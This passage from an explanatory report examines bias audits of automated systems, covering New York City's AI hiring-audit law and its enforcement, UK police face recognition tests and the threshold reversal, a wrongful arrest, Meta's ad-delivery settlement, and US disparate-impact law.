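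The counts also show a mistake. Adding the Hispanic men and women gives 395 applicants, of whom the tool selected 172, but the row for all Hispanic applicants has 408 and 204. Thirteen people of unknown sex could explain the extra applicants, but not the 32 extra selections. With the lower figures, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.84 instead of 0.97. Employers' reports probably contain similar errors, since the city published this one in its own example table.

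According to a note under the example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, which is very unlikely, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51. If only 38 were Black, in line with the share among the other applicants, and the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would still fall to 0.77.

The table cannot show whether the tool picked the best candidates or whether recruiters followed its advice. It gives no results by age or disability. It also does not show how any one employer's applicants fared, because the vendor pooled the records.

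For tools that produce a score, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so the ratio of two groups' scoring rates can understate the disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top-scoring 10 percent of applicants, it interviews 12.2 percent of one group and 7.8 percent of the other, a ratio of 0.64.

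### What employers have published

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits the way a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Most of the employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

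The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some had no jobs in the city, and others may not have used a tool that the law covers. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A missing report could mean that an employer is exempt, has never heard of the law or is hiding a bad result.

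Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but interviews with auditors by Groves and colleagues (2024) suggest that published results are more favourable than audit results overall. According to Wright and colleagues' summary of the interviews, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The auditors were giving impressions, not measurements, but they had seen unpublished results.

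In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Of these audits, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. The first study found that 2.3 percent of individual ratios were below 0.8, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. A complete audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3 percent of ratios were below 0.8 and these were scattered at random, about 42 percent of audits would contain at least one.

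The reports varied widely in quality. In 83 percent of audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if everyone with a missing label belonged to the group in question and had been rejected. On that assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If applicants with missing labels resembled the others in race and sex, 28 percent of the ratios were below 0.8.

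Some of the test data was worthless because one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which gives roughly equal results for every group whatever the real tool does. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue posted identical results, probably because the auditor had pooled their data. More than half of the audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rules require.

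Basic facts were often missing as well. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer started using the tool in 86 percent of audits, although the law requires it. They could not find the type of job in 62 percent, though the law does not require that. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list unreliable data and the choice of groups and metrics among the law's problems. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells software for these audits.

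### The State Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025, and published the results in December 2025 as Audit Report 2024-N-6. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results.

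All 32 companies in the review came from lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore found problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, and it could not show how many other employers should have published an audit but did not.

The city relied on complaints to find those employers, and according to Hoodline (2026), the city received two about these tools in the whole period. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline might not have produced many complaints, because the department asks people to give the name and type of the tool. An applicant whose employer illegally failed to send a notice is unlikely to know either.

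The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, carries out these audits. The department promised to track complaints properly, check that audits are up to date and get technical help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises because better complaint handling will achieve little if hardly anyone complains.

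The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions, prices and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study and public report on how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. These changes make stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but the department could just as easily spend its new resources on hidden fees. Its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explains how to complain but has no list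 of published audits.

### Publication and confidentiality

Publishing audit reports lets outsiders find errors, compare tools and notice when a disparity grows from year to year. Companies have several reasons to keep reports private, some better than others.

Trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding a table of impact ratios, because the results reveal almost nothing about how a model works. The argument is stronger for source code and for test cases, which an auditor may want to reuse. A report can explain how the auditor chose the cases without printing them.

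The privacy of small groups is a more serious concern. If a company reports that three Native American women applied and the tool rejected all three, anyone who knows that a particular woman in that group applied also knows her result. Leaving out the group's row may not help, because a reader can often recover it by subtracting the other groups from the total. The publisher then has to hide a second row, merge small groups or combine several years of data.

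New York's rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This does little for privacy, because the employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate. It is also a poor statistical rule, because it is based on a group's share of the data rather than its size. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable result. In one example in the rules, with only 168 applicants, the auditor must include the ratio for a group of four men. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, auditors had left out a fifth of the ratios under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

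Legal risk probably keeps more reports private than either of these. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and Local Law 144 offers the employer no protection. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine for publishing nothing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine. DLA Piper suggests that employers have lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally prevents an opponent from obtaining the lawyers' advice. This can help a company find and fix a problem, but nobody outside the company can check that it did.

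The federal government's retreat from disparate-impact law removes only part of this risk, because applicants and state agencies can still sue. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, criticises the retreat in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

Some employers have avoided the problem by giving up the tools, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports. Applicants benefit if the abandoned tool was worse than the recruiters who replaced it. But recruiters can be biased too, and no law makes employers publish selection rates for decisions people make without software.

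From October 2027, Connecticut courts judging a discrimination claim may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This gives employers a reason to test and keep records, but it does not require them to do an audit or publish one, and an employer that expects a bad result may still prefer not to test. Legislators could encourage testing more strongly by barring the use of audits in court, but this would take evidence away from people harmed by a biased tool.

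Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register each audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish all the audits in one place and keep the old versions. An employer could then hide a bad report only by giving up the tool or breaking the law. Employers could still claim to be exempt, so the city could also require every employer that uses screening software to file a short statement naming the software and, if there is no audit, explaining why none is needed.

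## What happens after an audit finds a problem

An audit report repairs nothing by itself. The owner of the system has to decide what to do about the finding, and its main options are these:

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | The disparity is much smaller at another setting | The system misses more of the cases it should catch |
| Retrain the model | Faulty data or a faulty label caused the disparity | Another group may do worse afterwards |
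| Replace the system | A better product exists | Replacement takes time, and the new system needs its own audit |
| Add human review | Reviewers know things that the system does not | They may accept most of what it suggests |
| Withdraw the system | It does little good, or nobody can repair it | Whatever takes its place may be biased too |
| Pay compensation | The owner can identify the people it harmed | The system stays as it was |
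| Dispute the finding | The auditor made a mistake | Technical objections can delay a repair |
| Do nothing | The disparity is trivial or well justified | The harm continues, and the owner now knows about it |

Owners often try several of these responses in turn. Amsterdam retrained its welfare fraud model and later withdrew it. The US tax agency introduced a new scoring model. A pause is a milder form of withdrawal. Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

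Changing a threshold is usually the quickest fix because it needs no new data or training. In US hiring, though, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can lower the pass mark for all applicants, which usually brings the groups' selection rates closer together, but it then has more people to interview.

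### The test of the UK police database

British police forces share the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million custody images (photographs of people police have detained). An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, can search these images for similar faces. A trained operator compares the results by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. It adds that police must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other support before acting on it.

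The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the database's algorithm in the winter of 2023. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method:

1. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, and some from the police cadets. They included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people, who had stated their own ethnicity.
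2. There were 3,914 photographs, nearly ten per person. Some imitated custody images, and the rest were selfies or pictures that someone else had taken with a phone or camera.
3. The laboratory built a database of about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups.
4. It added one photograph of each volunteer and searched for the volunteers with the other 3,513. The share of searches that found the right person is the true positive identification rate.
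5. It also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who had no photograph in the database. Any result above the threshold was then a mistake. The share of these searches that returned somebody is the false positive identification rate.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a similarity-score threshold of 0.9, it made no false matches but found the right person only 91.9 percent of the time. That rate was 98 percent for Asian people, 91 percent for White people and 87 percent for Black people. At 0.8, false matches appeared, and results differed sharply between most groups.

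| Group | False positive identification rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

The exact ratios are uncertain. A rate of 0.04 percent among 168 White volunteers with about ten photographs each is roughly one false match. The 60 Black women had about 58, but photographs of the same woman resemble each other, so a few women could have produced most of them. Chance is still a poor explanation for the gap. Even if only six Black volunteers and one White volunteer were affected, counting each person once, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.02.

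These rates also don't carry over directly to police work. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test one, which makes false matches more likely, and the test photographs were mostly of good quality. The tested software was also old. Its manufacturer, Cognitec, had released that version, 5.5, in 2020 and had since reached 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

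The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match puts people in the database at risk, because they may appear on a list of candidates for a crime they had nothing to do with. A false match does not harm the unknown person in the search photograph.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, show how they responded. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that a useful tactic now produced few results, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

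The forces had a serious reason to object. A missing lead can leave a burglary or rape unsolved, and officers are supposed to check every lead before they act on it. But the number of possible matches is a poor measure of what they lost, because it includes wrong matches. The stricter setting removed three quarters of the results, while in the laboratory a threshold of 0.9 removed only about 8 percent of the correct matches. Either most of the lost results were wrong matches, or real security camera pictures are so much worse than the test photographs that many correct matches score low.

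The NPCC could have investigated which explanation was right. If forces had recorded the outcome of each lead, the NPCC could have compared the scores of matches that other evidence later confirmed with those of matches that produced no result, and looked for a setting in between. The published documents mention only the fall in leads and the complaints.

### Publication in December 2025

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs heard the findings. Its summary said that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but gave no error rates by group. It also said that the algorithm found the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the threshold police used, which implies a threshold well below 0.9. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the threshold,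 so outsiders cannot work out which false positive rates are closest to those in use.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that it heard only the week before, and calls this disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. If the ICO had been told in 2024, it could have asked then why the forces wanted the old threshold back.

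The Home Office stresses the human checks, which were already required before the test. After the findings, the police reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. According to the NPCC's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a database search by November 2025. That is some reassurance, although a force could only report an arrest that it recognised as wrongful and traced to the software. The APCC (2025), which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said the absence of known harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design" in a statement from its leads on forensics and race disparity, among others.

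### An arrest in Southampton

On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. A database search had matched his face to footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day and was held for almost ten hours. He says the man in the footage looked about 18 and had no beard, a bigger nose and lighter skin. His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him.

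Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Publicly, the force apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying it was based on officers' own visual assessment. One arrest cannot show whether the algorithm's higher error rate for Asian people was to blame, since the algorithm also makes mistakes on White people. But if the force's account is right, the human check failed, and the Home Office had relied on that check as a safeguard. An officer also told Choudhury that the case did not need to be passed on for wider learning because a strategic review was already under way.

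Choudhury is suing for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection law, the right to private life and the Equality Act 2010, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. The Act requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by failing to check whether its live face recognition software was biased. British forces therefore have a legal reason to test their software before anyone has proved harm. In January 2026 South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man it had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match and held for 13 hours.

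### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm comes from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. At every threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches and made no false matches in any group.

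Differences reappeared outside that range. At 2,010, 5 percent of all searches for absent people returned somebody. That rate was 8.2 percent for people in their twenties and 2.8 percent for those over 41, but the laboratory reported no significant difference by ethnicity. At 7,727, the algorithm found 95.3 percent of Black men and 90.2 percent of Black women.

The new algorithm is clearly better than the old one, but its perfect score also means that the test has become too easy. With no false matches among 60 Black women, up to 5 percent of Black women could still be prone to them, and the test did not include the blurred pictures or the 19 million images of real use. In its *Summary* (2025) of the replacement test, the Home Office promises to monitor the system and says that police can change its settings as a matter of operational policy. This could allow another reversal like the one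 in 2024, so the monitoring should record every change of threshold and the reason for it.

### The inspectorate's findings in November 2026

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its report on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage of it. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software. Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures showing several faces. Forces had also kept custody images they should have deleted, which puts more people at risk of a false match.

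The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, gives the inspectors' figures of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match. This is much closer to the 56 percent of 2024 than to the 14 percent under the stricter threshold. It suggests police were still using a permissive setting, although the total may include searches of other databases.

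These findings weaken the claim that human checks protect the public from the bias, but they do not show that the checks usually fail. The inspectorate described the worst cases as few, and Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on face recognition, welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Nobody has published how many wrong matches pass both checks, a figure that would settle the matter.

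A week before the report, the government announced plans for a new law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police and a single independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. If Parliament passes it, the next regulator might learn about a biased algorithm earlier than a week before the press does. To guarantee this, the proposals would need to include a duty to report test results promptly.

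### Whether audits lead to change

An organisation can easily accept an audit's recommendations. When the ICO audited five police forces' use of face recognition, the forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. It is harder to establish whether a system improved, because somebody has to test it again and work out what would have happened without the audit.

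Raji and Buolamwini tried to do this in 2019. They retested the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named and also tested two that it had not, Amazon and Kairos. All five offered similar services.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 | Errors on darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 4.4% | 17.0% |
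| Kairos | No | 6.6% | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | 8.7% | 31.4% |

The named companies improved within seven months of the first audit. The two companies it had not named had error rates for darker-skinned women close to those the named companies had started with, which fits the idea that being named prompted the improvements. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were just two unnamed companies, nobody had measured them in 2017, and they may have started worse or invested less in face analysis for other reasons. Reusing the same photographs also favours companies that had studied the first audit.

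Amazon disputed the result, arguing that classifying a face as male or female is a different task from identifying a person, and that the test did not use its recommended settings. The first point is correct, but it does not explain the errors on the task the researchers tested. In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling face recognition to US police for a year, and it later extended the ban. The audit may have contributed, but its effect is impossible to separate from that of the protests.

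These companies responded quickly to publicity because the test was simple and customers could switch to a competitor. A British suspect cannot choose which algorithm the police use, and many employers risk little by ignoring New York City's hiring law because it is weakly enforced.

### Meta's advertising settlement

A court settlement can require a company to fix the problem and set a target for the fix, as Meta's did. Earlier audits had shown that Facebook delivered housing and job advertisements unevenly by race and sex, even when the advertiser had asked for a broad audience, because its algorithm predicted who would respond. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed, and agreed to stop using one targeting tool and build a new system to reduce disparities in who saw housing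 advertisements.

Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who have seen an advertisement so far with everyone eligible to see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 40 percent of the views, the system changes how much it bids to show the advertisement to different people. Meta estimates race from names and locations and adds random noise to protect privacy. By the end of 2023, the gap between views and eligible audience had to be 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race. An outside firm checked the figures, and the court's oversight was due to last until June 2026.

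Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined both the terms and the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They found three weaknesses in the terms:

- The target counts views, not people. A thousand women who each see an advertisement four times count the same as 4,000 women who see it once.
- Meta can meet it by levelling down. If men have 6,000 views and women 4,000, removing 2,000 of the men's views closes the gap without helping any woman find a home.
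- Meta can meet it while applying the system only to small advertisers.

The researchers then bought real advertisements, with the same access as any other customer, to compare delivery with and without the system. The system reduced the differences between groups, as the settlement required. But it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. Part of the burden of the fix therefore fell on landlords and home seekers instead of Meta. An alternative method that the researchers tried reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

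The experiments cover a small number of advertisements, so they cannot establish the effect on all Facebook users. Anyone can check the criticism of the settlement's terms by arithmetic, without relying on the experiments. Before signing a settlement that sets a target, regulators could ask outside auditors to look for such loopholes.

### Legal force in the United States

In a US employment case about unequal results (disparate impact), the plaintiff must first trace the disparity to a particular practice. The employer can then defend that practice as necessary for the job. Even if the defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity. Most audits help only with the first step. An auditor who also tries other thresholds or training labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health care software, can provide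 evidence that such an alternative exists.

Continuing to use a system after a bad audit is not automatically intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination under the Constitution requires a decision-maker to have acted because of the effect on a group, not merely with knowledge of it. The law on unequal results therefore matters much more for most audit findings.

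The federal government has largely stopped enforcing that law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided that by the end of that September it would close complaints based only on unequal results. In December the Justice Department withdrew its rules against unequal results in programmes that receive federal money, and in its June 2026 opinion it went further and attacked the constitutional basis for such claims in employment. The department's case against Meta relied partly on this kind of claim, so it is unlikely to bring a similar one now. The statutes remain in force, and courts don't have to follow the department's opinion.

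**Private lawsuits.** The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

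The case did not begin with an audit. Mobley could see his own rejections but not how the system treated other people. The case matters for auditing because a vendor has more reason to test its software if it can be held liable as an agent. A plaintiff whose claim is not dismissed can also ask the court to order the vendor to hand over internal data that outside auditors could not otherwise obtain.

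**State enforcement.** States have kept their own laws, and some have extended them. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that the company had failed to test its lending model for unequal results. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted rules that apply its law on unequal results to automated hiring tools.

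California's rules on automated hiring systems, which took effect in October 2025, allow a court to consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. The rules do not require an audit, but they do require employers to keep relevant records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that regulators have made clear that an employer remains responsible when software makes or strongly influences the decision. In July 2026 the state's legislators were considering bills that would require testing and disclosure from employers and developers.

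An employer that finds a disparity and repairs it can use the audit in its defence. If the employer ignores the disparity, a plaintiff can use the audit as evidence against it. A plaintiff can also cite the fact that an employer never tested.
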